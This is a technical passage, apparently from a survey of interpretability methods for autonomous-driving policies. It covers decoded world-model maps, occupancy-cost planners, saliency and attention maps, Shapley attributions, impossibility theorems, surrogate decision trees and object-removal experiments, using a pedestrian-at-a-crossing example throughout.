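Chen and colleagues use the map to explain the agent's failures, including two collisions. In the first, at a junction, the agent hit a vehicle that was missing from the map. They conclude that the agent had not recognised it, perhaps because it was hardly visible in the low-resolution camera image. In the second, another vehicle was partly in the agent's lane, but the map showed it entirely within its own lane. They suggest that the agent had rarely seen vehicles out of their lanes during training.

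Both explanations are plausible, but the decoder might have made the error in each case. The decoder learned from the same data as the rest of the agent, so it had also seen few vehicles out of their lanes. It could have moved the second vehicle into the usual place even if the latent state contained the correct position. The policy has its own layers and doesn't receive the decoder's map.

Researchers could check this by freezing the agent and training a new decoder on its latent states, using many examples of vehicles intruding into another lane. If the new decoder found the correct position, the information was in the latent state and the original decoder had failed to recover it. If several good decoders failed, the information was probably missing from the state, and the original explanation would be more credible.

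### The pedestrian is on the map and the car does not brake

Suppose the map correctly shows the pedestrian at the kerb, and the car drives on. The map supports, with a qualification, the conclusion that the agent noticed the pedestrian, but it doesn't show that the agent judged the situation safe, as an engineer might also conclude.

A latent state with two numbers can show why. The first, $z_1$, is high when a person stands near the road, and the second, $z_2$, is high when painted stripes are ahead. The decoder draws a pedestrian when $z_1$ exceeds 0.5, and the policy brakes when $z_2$ exceeds 0.5. If people in the training data nearly always wait at painted crossings, both networks will appear to work. At an unpainted crossing, the state might be $(0.9, 0.1)$. The map then shows the pedestrian, but the car keeps its speed because the policy never learned to use $z_1$.

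The same map could also come from a policy that does use $z_1$. In Chen and colleagues' reward, each step adds the car's speed in metres per second, with a penalty above 8, and a collision subtracts 200, so one collision cancels 25 steps at 8 metres per second. A policy trained on this reward might respond to the pedestrian but keep going because people at the kerb rarely stepped out during training. An engineer would fix a policy that ignores $z_1$ with more varied training scenes, and one that uses it perhaps with a higher collision penalty, but the map doesn't show which repair is needed.

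An accurate map may not prove that the state contains the pedestrian. A decoder trained on many scenes with people beside painted stripes can learn to draw a person wherever it finds stripes. It would be right at most busy crossings and wrong at empty ones, so researchers need to test it on both.

As with a policy's inputs, researchers have to change this information to find out whether the policy uses it. Here, they would alter only the part of the state that puts the pedestrian on the map. Chen and colleagues did not run such a test. They acknowledge that their framework explains how the model understands its surroundings but gives no intuition about how it makes decisions, because the policy learns without planning through the model.

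### Maps of imagined driving

Imitation learning can use the same arrangement. Hu, Corrado and colleagues trained a system called MILE on recordings of an expert driver in CARLA (*Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving*, 2022). MILE converts camera images into a bird's-eye grid of features and compresses the grid into a vector. It learns to use the resulting latent state to reconstruct the image, reproduce a labelled bird's-eye map and copy the expert's action.

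MILE uses images of 600 by 960 pixels, far larger than those in the 2020 agent. Resolution matters because a decoder cannot recover a pedestrian who does not appear in the camera image. Hu's thesis, *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2022), shows a red traffic light almost disappearing and a pedestrian becoming harder to see as the resolution falls.

MILE can also keep driving without new camera images, which its developers call driving in imagination. The policy chooses an action from the current state, the world model predicts the next state, and the decoder turns that state into a map. Repeating these steps produces a sequence of maps. In one example in the thesis, MILE drives through a roundabout this way.

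Semantic Predictive Control forecasts the results of several candidate actions, whereas MILE's imagined maps follow the actions of its own policy. MILE's maps are therefore predictions of what the car will do, and researchers can compare them with what it later does. For example, the prediction was wrong if the imagined car stops before the crossing and the real one drives through.

In ordinary driving, though, the policy acts on the current state and does not use the imagined sequence. If that sequence shows the car hitting the pedestrian, it warns the engineer that the policy may be about to drive into someone, but it does not make the policy brake.

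In 2022, MILE improved on the best earlier driving score in CARLA by 31 per cent, in a town and weather absent from its training data. That figure is for the whole system, so it does not separate the map's effect from that of the larger images or the world model.

An overlapping team had earlier trained a network on 30 hours of real city driving to forecast segmentation, depth and motion while it learned to imitate the driver (Hu, Cotter and colleagues, 2020, *Probabilistic Future Prediction for Video Scene Understanding*). In open-loop tests, its average steering error was 0.033, compared with 0.043 for the same kind of network trained on control alone, and its speed error was 0.026, compared with 0.039. These results suggest that learning to forecast a readable scene gave the policy better features.

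That policy does not use the forecasts. To produce a forecast, the system adds a random vector to its features. At one junction, four different vectors gave four futures, in which the car waited, went straight, turned left or turned right. The control network receives the features but not the random vector, so it gives the same command whichever future is displayed. A passenger could see a forecast of a left turn while the car turned right. Hu and colleagues left conditioning the policy on its forecasts to future work.

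Other imitation methods divide driving into levels. One is Hierarchical Interpretable Imitation Learning, an end-to-end method that the survey *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) cites. *Interpretable Motion Planner for Urban Driving via Hierarchical Imitation Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a similarly named planner. Its upper level finds a route on a grid, and its lower level generates a path that the car can drive. In such a hierarchy, the readable output is part of the reason for the action only if the lower level depends on that output. If the lower level instead uses the features from which the output is decoded, the uncertainty is the same as with MILE.

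### A planner with a cost for occupied space

In *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020), Sadat, Casas and colleagues present P3, a system that removes much of this uncertainty because its planner calculates costs directly from the predicted map. They criticise designs in which perception and planning share features but have separate output branches, because the planner can then ignore what the perception branch has detected.

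P3 uses lidar and a detailed road map to predict which places other road users will occupy. It divides the ground into cells 0.4 metres wide and gives each cell a probability of being occupied at half-second intervals up to five seconds ahead. Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians have separate layers, and there are further layers for road users hidden from view. The planner then samples possible paths $\tau$ and adds up a safety cost for each:

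$$f_o(\tau) = \sum_t \sum_c \big[\,w_c\, o_c(\tau,t,0) + w_{cv}\, o_c(\tau,t,\lambda)\, v(\tau,t)\,\big].$$

Here $o_c(\tau,t,0)$ is the highest probability of class $c$ in any cell that the car would cover at time $t$. The second term expands this area slightly by a safety margin $\lambda$ and multiplies the probability by the car's speed $v$. Training sets the weights $w_c$ and $w_{cv}$. The planner adds further costs for discomfort, broken traffic rules and lack of progress, then selects the path with the lowest total cost.

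Suppose that the two weights for pedestrians at the crossing are 5 and 1, and that the car would enter the pedestrian's cell at 10 metres per second. If the probability that the cell is occupied is $p$, with or without the margin, the safety cost of keeping speed is $5p + 10p = 15p$. Braking avoids the cell but adds 3 to the other costs, so the car brakes when $p$ exceeds 0.2. If the map shows the pedestrian in the road with a probability of 0.1, the car keeps going, and the engineer can see that this is because the safety cost is 1.5, less than the 3 that braking would add. If the engineer changed the probability to 0.3 and repeated the calculation, the car would brake. The map does not explain why the network predicted 0.1.

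Sadat and colleagues first tested P3 on recorded human driving, comparing it with pure imitation, NMP and PLT. In NMP, the planner and detector have separate branches. PLT plans around the predicted paths of other road users but trains its detector separately.

| Planner | Collisions within 5 seconds | Progress along the route |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 12.29% | 27.5 |
| NMP | 5.22% | 31.7 |
| PLT | 2.94% | 28.0 |
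| P3 | 1.78% | 27.6 |

P3 collided about a third as often as NMP but made 13 per cent less progress. This is the study's closest estimate of how much progress is lost by using the map in the decision, and it is only a rough one. Sadat and colleagues suggest that the consistent use of predictions made P3 safer, but they also credit its smoother forecasts and its check of the whole area the car covers. P3 made only slightly less progress than PLT, which also calculates costs from predicted road users.

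P3 also drove in a closed-loop test of 80 simulated scenes in which hidden vehicles cut across the car's route without reacting to it. P3 collided in 9.8 per cent of runs, against 18.5 per cent for a version that predicted individual paths instead of occupied areas. It also drove slightly slower, averaging a speed of 8.6 instead of 9.1. Both versions used their predictions to choose a path, so the test measures the benefit of a better kind of prediction, not the effect of connecting predictions to the planner.

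### World models and risk maps in 2025 and 2026

Most driving world models now operate on bird's-eye representations, according to Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Ego-Dynamics-Augmented World Model for Autonomous Driving with Zero-Shot Cross-Chassis Adaptation*. Such a representation can still be a grid of unlabelled features, and some recent designs use no perception labels. *WorldRFT* describes latent world models as a way to avoid these labels. A model trained without them has no labelled map to display unless someone adds a decoder later.

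When labels are available, developers often add a training task that uses them. *Risk-Aware Occupancy for Safety-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that end-to-end models commonly train shared bird's-eye features on detection, segmentation, mapping or occupancy. *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains one set of features for a road map, a risk forecast and the driving plan, and reports fewer collisions on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. As with IPC's segmentation, the labels can help in training even if the map doesn't influence any particular action.

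Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control (RaWMPC) returns to choosing actions by their forecast results. Sun, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, use a world model to predict what would follow from each of several candidate action sequences. Three decoders turn the predicted states into a segmentation, the probabilities of events such as collisions, and the car's future position and speed. The agent selects the sequence with the lowest cost,

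$$C = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \eta_k\Big(-D_k + \sum_j \lambda_j E_{k,j}\Big),$$

where $D_k$ is the distance gained toward the target at step $k$, $E_{k,j}$ is the probability of event $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is its severity. The weights $\eta_k$ make later steps count less.

The designer can assign a higher severity to hitting a pedestrian than to other events, and so directly control the car's decision at the crossing. Suppose keeping speed gains 1 metre in one step, and braking gains half a metre with no risk. If the severity is 20, the car brakes once the collision probability passes 2.5 per cent. If the severity is 2, it brakes only once the probability passes 25 per cent. As with IPC's costs, an accurate report of these numbers is faithful to the comparison between keeping speed and braking.

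Segmentation is more closely connected to the choice of action in RaWMPC than in IPC. RaWMPC's segmentation decoder computes attention scores that determine how much each region of the image contributes to each class. The event decoder mixes these scores with its own, so that a forecast of a vehicle collision draws more on the regions that contain vehicles. Removing the segmentation decoder could therefore change the collision probability, and so the action. However, the finished segmentation map still does not enter the cost function, and the mixing layer could learn to give the segmentation scores almost no weight. Researchers could measure the connection by setting those scores to zero and counting how often the selected action changes.

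RaWMPC's training also makes its forecasts of rejected actions more credible. Like IPC, it needs examples of accidents to learn to forecast them. In the simulator, Sun and colleagues make the agent try actions that it rates as dangerous, and the world model learns from the results. They report that RaWMPC outperforms earlier methods on Bench2Drive and NAVSIM without any expert demonstrations. They also claim that it is more interpretable, but those benchmarks do not measure interpretability.

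*Driving on Registers, Reasoning on Risk* (2026) measures more directly whether a planner uses its map. Its system, RRDrive, feeds a map of risk into both the network that generates candidate paths and the one that scores them. On the NAVSIM score, which has a maximum of 1, RRDrive reached 0.9367 without the map, 0.9400 with a map predicted from its sensors and 0.9506 with the true map. A planner that ignored the map would gain nothing from a more accurate one, so the last two figures suggest that RRDrive does use it. The predicted map gave only about a quarter of the gain from the true one. The main weakness was forecasting how moving hazards develop, such as whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb.

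These scores are averages over many scenes and do not show whether the map decided a particular action. Risk maps can also be harder to read than the maps they replace. In *Risk-Aware Occupancy for Safety-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, an object's risk depends mainly on its height instead of a detailed class label, with extra weight for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. An engineer who finds a high value beside the crossing knows that the planner received a high risk for that spot, but may not be able to tell from the value alone whether a person or a car was there.

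## Attribution scores and simplified copies of a trained policy

Forecasts and decoded maps describe a scene, but they do not show which parts of the input changed the steering or braking. Attribution methods try to measure this in a trained policy, scoring single pixels, larger regions or listed features. A surrogate is a simplified copy that an engineer can use to predict the policy's next action. Neither approach requires the policy to forecast anything, so both also work on agents trained purely by imitation.

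### Heat maps of a camera image

Gradient saliency is the simplest attribution for images. If $y$ is one output of the policy, such as the strength of braking, and $x_{ij}$ is the value of one pixel, the pixel's score is

$$S_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|.$$

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, yields the scores for all pixels at once. A high score means a tiny change to the pixel would change the braking. The score does not measure what would happen if the whole pedestrian disappeared. If the car at the crossing is already braking at the maximum of 1, slightly darkening the pedestrian's coat leaves the output at 1, so her pixels may score zero even though the car would release the brake if she were gone.

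Selvaraju and colleagues (2017) designed Grad-CAM to score larger regions. It usually works on the last convolutional layer of a network, where each feature map $A^k$ records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position of a coarse grid. For a grid with $Z$ positions, Grad-CAM computes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

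The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average effect of pattern $k$ on the output. To compute the heat map $L$, Grad-CAM multiplies each pattern's value at a position by its weight and adds the results. Suppose one pattern responds to people and has a weight of 0.1 for braking, while another responds to open road and has a weight of −0.06. If their values at the kerb are 4 and 1, the kerb scores 0.34. If their values in the empty lane are 0 and 5, the sum is −0.3, which Grad-CAM replaces with zero.

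Discarding negative values makes sense for a classifier, where a user wants to know which pixels support a label. But if a steering model's positive outputs mean right and its negative outputs mean left, the standard map shows only what pushes the car to the right. To see why the car turned left, an engineer has to compute the map for $-y$.

Bojarski and colleagues (2016) developed another method, VisualBackProp, for networks that steer from camera images. It averages the feature maps of each convolutional layer into a single image, enlarges the deepest of these images to the size of the one before it, and multiplies the two position by position. It repeats this with each earlier layer until the result is the size of the camera image, so a region stays bright only if it was active at every layer. The method uses no gradients. In a 2017 follow-up, they shifted the highlighted objects sideways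 in the image. The steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the background.

### Does the map depend on the policy?

An edge detector would outline cars and lane markings without any access to the policy, so a heat map that outlines them may not explain what the policy does. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this problem on image classifiers. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working backwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared the maps of normally trained networks with those of networks trained on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative signals as it propagates gradients backwards, produced nearly the same maps even after they had randomised the upper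 layers. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed.

VisualBackProp would fail part of this test because it uses only a network's convolutional layers. In a typical steering network, fully connected layers then turn the convolutional features into a command. Randomising the fully connected layers would ruin the steering but leave the map unchanged. The map can therefore show which patterns reach those layers, but not what the layers do with them.

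Driving researchers sometimes cite the randomisation tests as evidence against saliency maps in general. Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025), in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, write that many saliency maps stay the same after randomisation, and argue for models that produce an action and a verbal reason together. They also cite a survey for cases where Grad-CAM highlighted road edges that the policy never used. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests, so these cases suggest a separate weakness, which is that a map can depend on the policy's weights and still highlight the wrong region.

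Binder and colleagues (2023) replied that the tests are a poor way to rank attribution methods. A method that produced meaningless noise would pass easily, because the noise would differ each time. Failing is also weaker evidence against a method than it appears. When researchers randomise only the upper layers, strong signals from the lower layers are still likely to influence the output heavily, so even a correct map should keep some of its old shape. The tests can still detect a map that does not respond at all to a relevant part of the network.

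People can also read too much into a saliency map that does depend on the policy. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used saliency maps to explain agents that play Atari games, and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They then tested some of the claims experimentally. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a wall of bricks and can score many points by sending it through a tunnel in the wall. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for tunnels. But when they mirrored the wall, the bright area did not follow the tunnel as this explanation would require. They concluded that saliency maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Similarly, when a driving heat map highlights a pedestrian, an engineer has reason to remove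 the pedestrian from the scene and see whether the braking changes.

### Attention weights in steering networks

Some policies already compute something that looks like an attribution. An attention layer assigns a weight to each image region, with the weights adding up to 1, and multiplies the region's features by its weight before passing them on. A region with a weight of zero cannot influence the output through that layer, but a large weight doesn't guarantee influence, because later layers may not use the region's features.

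Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a steering network of this kind and tested it on three datasets with about 16 hours of recorded driving. The attention layer works on a grid of 10 by 20 cells. Adding this layer hardly reduced accuracy. On recordings from the company Comma.ai, the average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, compared with 2.54 degrees for a similar network without attention.

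The range comes from a training setting that encourages the network to spread its attention over the image. Three versions of the network, trained with different values of this setting, steered about equally well but produced visibly different heat maps. Each map may correctly show its own network's weights, but the size of the highlighted area depends partly on the value the designer chose.

Kim and Canny tested which highlighted regions affected the steering prediction. They point out that an attention layer has to pass on anything that could be relevant, such as a bush where road signs often stand, and that later layers make the final decision. They sampled 500 points from the heat map, grouped them into regions, blacked out each region in turn and measured how much worse the prediction became. They treated regions with no detectable effect as spurious and left them out of the final map.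 These made up 62 per cent of the regions on the Comma.ai data and 58 per cent on a set of motorway recordings.

The filter can also remove regions that matter. If either lane marking is enough to locate the lane, blacking out only the left or only the right one doesn't change the network's output. The filter would then discard both, although the network needs at least one. Black patches are also unlike anything in normal driving, so the patch itself may change the output.

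Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention*, built attention into an imitation learner for the CARLA simulator. Their network divides the image into 48 overlapping boxes and learns separate attention weights for each navigation command, so the attention map for "turn right" can differ from the one for "go straight". On a benchmark of 1,200 episodes, the agent succeeded in 84 per cent, against 69 per cent for a version without attention. That version processed the whole image at once, so some of the improvement may come from the boxes. The network controls only the steering, while the car moves at a constant throttle, averaging about 10 kilometres per hour, so the attention maps cannot explain braking.

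Cultrera and colleagues illustrate their maps with examples but do not test them by masking. Another of their experiments suggests that the attention weights may carry information about position as well as importance. The network adds up the weighted features of all 48 boxes, and the sum does not record where each box was. When the researchers made the network score each box independently of the others, success on routes with one turn fell from 97 to 47 per cent. In the full model, a box on the right could therefore receive a high weight to indicate that the junction is on the right, even if many other boxes contain the same stretch of road.

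Attention maps can also miss something that should matter. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) includes driving scenes in which the maps fail to capture the correct cause of the behaviour. It also discusses right turns, where a driver should look both ways before turning. If a map highlights only one direction, an engineer cannot tell whether the policy ignored traffic from the other direction or took it into account without the map showing it.

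### Dividing a braking decision between two features

Some policies receive a list of measurements instead of an image. Engineers often explain these policies with Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a group's winnings among its players according to what each contributes. Here, the measurements are the players and the policy's output is the amount to divide.

Suppose a policy's braking output depends on whether a pedestrian is near and whether the car is fast:

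| Features present | Braking output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Pedestrian near | 0.4 |
| Car fast | 0.2 |
| Both | 1.0 |

To calculate the pedestrian's share, an engineer adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the increase that the pedestrian causes. If she comes first, braking rises from 0 to 0.4. If speed comes first, she raises it from 0.2 to 1.0, an increase of 0.8. The average is 0.6. Speed adds 0.2 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, so its share is 0.4. For any set $N$ of $n$ features, the same calculation is

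$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present.

The shares add up to the full output of 1.0, but they don't show how the features work together. The braking for the pedestrian alone and for speed alone adds up to only 0.6. The remaining 0.4 appears only when both are present, and the calculation splits it equally between them. A different policy might brake at 0.6 for the pedestrian alone, 0.4 for speed alone and 1.0 for both, and it would have the same Shapley values. But if the car approached the same pedestrian slowly, the first policy would brake at 0.4 and the second at 0.6.

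Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates Shapley values instead of computing them exactly. The engineer must decide how to represent an absent feature. A network cannot run without a value for speed, so the method substitutes one, for example from a set of reference scenes. A different set can produce different Shapley values for the same decision.

### The impossibility theorems

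Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large group of attribution methods share this weakness. Their main result concerns methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the current input $x$ and the average output over the reference inputs $x'$:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(f,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'}[f(x')].$$

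An attribution method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. Both properties hold for SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, and for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the current one. The theorem also assumes that the possible models are varied enough to behave one way near the current input and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

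Under these assumptions, suppose an engineer uses the scores to decide whether the policy would brake harder if the pedestrian stood a metre closer. Call the chance of correctly answering "yes" the sensitivity and the chance of correctly answering "no" the specificity, each for the least favourable policy. The theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

which is no better than guessing at random.

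A policy with a single feature, the distance to the pedestrian, shows why. Suppose it brakes at 0.6 when she is 10 metres away and at 0.2 on average over the reference scenes. By completeness, the score for distance must be 0.4. Two policies can both fit this description even if, at 9 metres, policy A brakes at 0.8 and policy B at 0.4, because differences at other distances can keep their averages equal. Any rule based only on the score must make the same prediction for A and B, with the same probability. If it predicts "brakes harder at 9 metres than at 10" with probability $q$, it is right about A with probability $q$ and about B with probability $1-q$, and these always add up to 1.

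The theorem rules out a guarantee for a varied family of models, though the scores may still be accurate for some policies, and a guarantee is possible if the family is simple. In a linear policy, for example, each feature has the same effect everywhere, so a nonzero score reveals the direction of that effect once we know whether the feature is above or below its average. The theorem also does not cover methods that are not complete, such as plain gradients. These correctly describe the response to a small enough change, but a change of a metre may be far too large.

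Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs. An engineer can find out whether the policy brakes harder in a particular scene when the pedestrian is at 9 metres by moving the pedestrian there and running the policy once more.

### Ranking the vehicles around a planner

When a planner receives a list of objects, researchers can more easily check whether an explanation picks out the right one. *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) represents each nearby vehicle by its speed, position, orientation and size. Its attention layers combine this information with the route and produce a path for the car. Renz and colleagues rank the vehicles by the total attention each one receives from the part of the network that generates the path.

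PlanT's ranking of vehicles was tested with a different driver, the rule-based program that PlanT had learned to imitate. At each step, PlanT ranks the vehicles, and the program drives with access to only the top-ranked one. The program's driving score, as a percentage of its score with access to all vehicles, measures the quality of the ranking.

| How the vehicle was chosen | Relative driving score |
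|---|---|
| Closest vehicle | 29.13 |
| PlanCNN, by removing vehicles | 82.83 |
| PlanT, by attention | 96.82 |

For PlanCNN, an image-based planner with the same training data, Renz and colleagues removed each vehicle from the input in turn and ranked the vehicles by how much the planned path changed.

PlanT's score shows that its top-ranked vehicle is usually the one the rule-based program needs to avoid. In one example, PlanT ranked a distant vehicle above two nearer ones that were moving away quickly. In another, it gave the top rank to a car close behind and missed the relevant one.

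The score is weaker evidence about what PlanT uses. The program never follows PlanT's path, so the result would be the same if PlanT gave the right vehicle the most attention but did not use it to plan the path. This seems unlikely because PlanT drives well, but the test does not rule it out. The comparison with PlanCNN is also hard to interpret because both the planner and the ranking method differ. Removing a vehicle and measuring the change in the path is the more direct of the two ranking methods, so PlanCNN's lower score may correctly show that it relies on less relevant vehicles.

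The original PlanT does not receive pedestrians as input, so its ranking cannot identify the person at the crossing. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) added pedestrians, roadworks and other objects to the input. The new planner achieved a driving score of 92.4 on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. They then altered its input to find out what it had learned. The planner still planned a path around roadworks that they had moved into the opposite lane, and it failed to react when they deleted the traffic cones but left the warning sign.

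These experiments did not test the attention scores, but they indicate what a ranking can leave out. If the roadworks ranked first whichever lane they were in, the ranking would be correct each time but would not show that the planner does not take their position into account.

Another fault would not appear in a ranking of important vehicles because it involves the car's own angle. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car in scenes where it should have waited behind an obstacle for oncoming traffic. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planner abruptly switched to normal driving speed. The program it imitates starts to turn out only when the road is clear, so the planner had learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that it could go.

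### Copying a policy into a decision tree

A surrogate is itself a policy, so it predicts the action in the next frame, which an attribution for the current frame does not. Surrogates are often decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether a pedestrian is within 15 metres, and the results determine the action.

To fit a tree, an engineer records what the policy does in many situations. Suppose that in 100 recorded situations it brakes 40 times and keeps its speed 60 times. The fitting algorithm tries splitting the situations by many features and thresholds, and keeps the split that best separates the two actions. Splitting by whether the pedestrian is within 15 metres might give a near group, where the policy brakes in 38 of 45 situations, and a far group, where it brakes in 2 of 55. The algorithm then looks for the next split within each group, perhaps by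 speed.

Like other models trained by imitation, a tree fitted only to the policy's own drives lacks examples of recovering from mistakes. A procedure called DAgger supplies them. The engineer lets the tree drive, records what the original policy would have done in every state the tree reaches, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. Repeating this several times covers more of the states where the tree needs examples.

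VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), adds a weight for each state:

$$w(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \min_{a} Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

This is the value of following the policy minus the value of the worst action, so it is large where a mistake would have serious consequences. In the crossing example with a penalty of 100 for hitting the pedestrian, keeping speed on a clear road is worth 4.10 and braking is worth 1.64, so the weight is 2.46. If the risk of a collision is 50 per cent, braking is still worth 1.64 but keeping speed is worth −32.35, and the weight rises to 33.99. VIPER would therefore sample the dangerous state about 14 times as often as the clear road when fitting the tree. It needs a value function or a substitute for one, which a policy trained purely by imitation may lack.

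Small trees also allow formal proofs. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree for a toy version of Pong and proved that the tree never loses. The proof applies only to the tree, not the network it copied. If engineers prove that a surrogate always brakes for pedestrians but install the original network in the car, the network may still fail to brake.

### Why agreement on single steps misleads

Researchers can measure how often a surrogate and its policy choose the same action, but a high percentage can be deceptive. If they agree on 99 per cent of steps and the disagreements are independent, the chance that they agree for 100 steps in a row is

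$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

At ten steps per second, 100 steps cover only ten seconds of driving. To have a 90 per cent chance of matching the policy on all 100, the surrogate would have to match it on about 99.9 per cent of steps.

A surrogate's disagreements with the driving policy it copies are rarely independent. In a closed-loop test, one error makes the next more likely. If the disagreements all occur in a few difficult scenes, the surrogate will match the policy perfectly in most ten-second periods but be wrong in the scenes an investigator cares about. If the policy brakes on 1 per cent of steps, a surrogate that never brakes can still reach 99 per cent agreement.

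*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence of how much the choice of training states matters. The researchers copied a large network into trees with and without DAgger and measured each tree's reward in four driving tasks. The last three tasks involve keeping simulated traffic flowing smoothly. The table also includes their own design, the Interpretable Continuous Control Tree.

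| Policy | Lane keeping | Single-lane ring | Multi-lane ring | Figure of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree copied without DAgger | −359.0 | 123.2 | 503.2 | 831.1 |
| Tree copied with DAgger | 395.2 | 121.5 | 1,249.4 | 1,113.8 |
| Control tree, two features per leaf | 458.5 | 121.9 | 1,280.4 | 1,088.6 |
| Large network | 478.2 | 121.7 | 1,011.9 | 1,104.3 |

In lane keeping, the tree copied without DAgger had 256 leaves (endpoints) and performed very badly. The DAgger tree came much closer to the network with only 16, so the first tree did not fail because it had too few leaves.

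Reward is also an imperfect measure of how closely a copy matches the original. On the multi-lane ring, the DAgger tree earned 23 per cent more reward than the average for the network it imitated. Some of the gap may be due to the network's results, which varied widely between training runs. Still, a copy that drives better than the original is not an exact guide to what the original will do.

### Control trees that are the policy

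Interpretable Continuous Control Trees avoid the copying problem because the tree itself drives the car. Paleja and colleagues train it directly by reinforcement learning. This is difficult because training relies on gradients, which need smooth changes, while a tree makes abrupt yes-or-no decisions.

Each question in the tree starts as a weighted combination of all the features. The tree then keeps only the feature with the largest weight and turns the result into a yes or no. In an example from the paper, two features have values 2 and 3 and weights 2 and 1, and the threshold is 1. The tree drops the second feature and computes $2 \times 2 - 1 = 3$, which is positive, so it takes the left branch. The tree stays readable throughout training because training uses this hard decision to select the action, though it calculates the gradients as if the decision had been smooth.

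Earlier methods trained a smooth tree first and simplified it afterward. When Paleja and colleagues did this in the lane-keeping task, the average reward fell from 464.7 to about −43,500. The simplified tree was readable, but it no longer behaved like the trained policy.

Each leaf of a control tree contains a short formula instead of a fixed action. In the two-feature version, the formula might calculate the steering angle from the car's position in the lane and its heading. The lane-keeping tree has 16 leaves, so each decision involves four tests and one formula. The tree has 125 parameters, compared with 69,377 in the large network.

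Paleja and colleagues report that their trees outperform neural networks by up to 33 per cent. That number comes from the multi-lane ring, where they compare the trees with the average of three networks, one of which did very badly. The best of the three earned 1,239.5, about 3 per cent less than the control tree. In the figure of eight, the DAgger copy earned slightly more than the control tree. So training the tree directly did not always produce a better driver than copying with DAgger, but it removed any doubt about whether the readable model and the driving policy agree.

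An engineer can follow a control tree's questions to a leaf and report exactly how the tree selected its action. The tree does not forecast the action's consequences or show why training produced a particular threshold. It also needs meaningful features as inputs. The lane-keeping task supplies 12 measurements, including the car's position, heading and speed. A car with cameras would need another network to extract such measurements from the images. If that network missed a pedestrian, the tree would correctly show that the car kept its speed because its inputs indicated that no one was near, but it would not explain why the network missed the pedestrian.

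## Experiments that alter the scene or the action

Researchers can test what a heat map suggests by altering the scene, for example by deleting a pedestrian, and running the policy again. They can also keep the scene the same and change the proposed action to see whether a forecast of the results depends on that action.

### Removing one object at a time

Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, used removal to find the object that makes a driver stop. They count an object as risky if it influences the driver, whether or not a collision is likely. They first trained a network on recorded driving to predict whether the driver will stop or go. When the network predicts a stop, the method deletes each tracked object in turn and runs the network again. The effect of object $k$ is

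$$\Delta_k = P(\text{go}\mid\text{scene without }k) - P(\text{go}\mid\text{scene}),$$

and the method selects the object with the largest effect. Suppose the network puts the probability of "go" at 10 per cent at the crossing. If deleting a parked van raises it to 12 per cent and deleting the pedestrian raises it to 85, the method selects the pedestrian.

The network uses partial convolutions, a type of layer first used to fill holes in photographs, to avoid replacing the pedestrian with an unfamiliar black patch. These layers compute features from the remaining pixels and ignore the deleted ones.

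The method beat a strong baseline by an average of 7.5 per cent at identifying the risky object in recordings of human driving from the Honda Research Institute. This score measures agreement with people's judgement of why a human driver stopped, so if the network had learned to stop for the parked van, correctly reporting this would count as an error. The network also only predicts a driver's behaviour and does not control a car.

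As with the two lane markings, removing one object at a time can miss a cause if another object, such as a second pedestrian at the kerb, is enough to produce the same action. Researchers can also remove objects in pairs, but a scene with ten objects has 45 pairs to test.

Deleting a pedestrian can also make the scene inconsistent. An oncoming car that had stopped for her remains stopped after she is gone, and may itself cause the policy to stop. To measure the effect of the editing, a researcher can erase an equally large piece of empty pavement. If that also changes "stop" to "go", deleting the pedestrian gives little evidence that the policy stopped for her.

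### Generating an image that changes the decision

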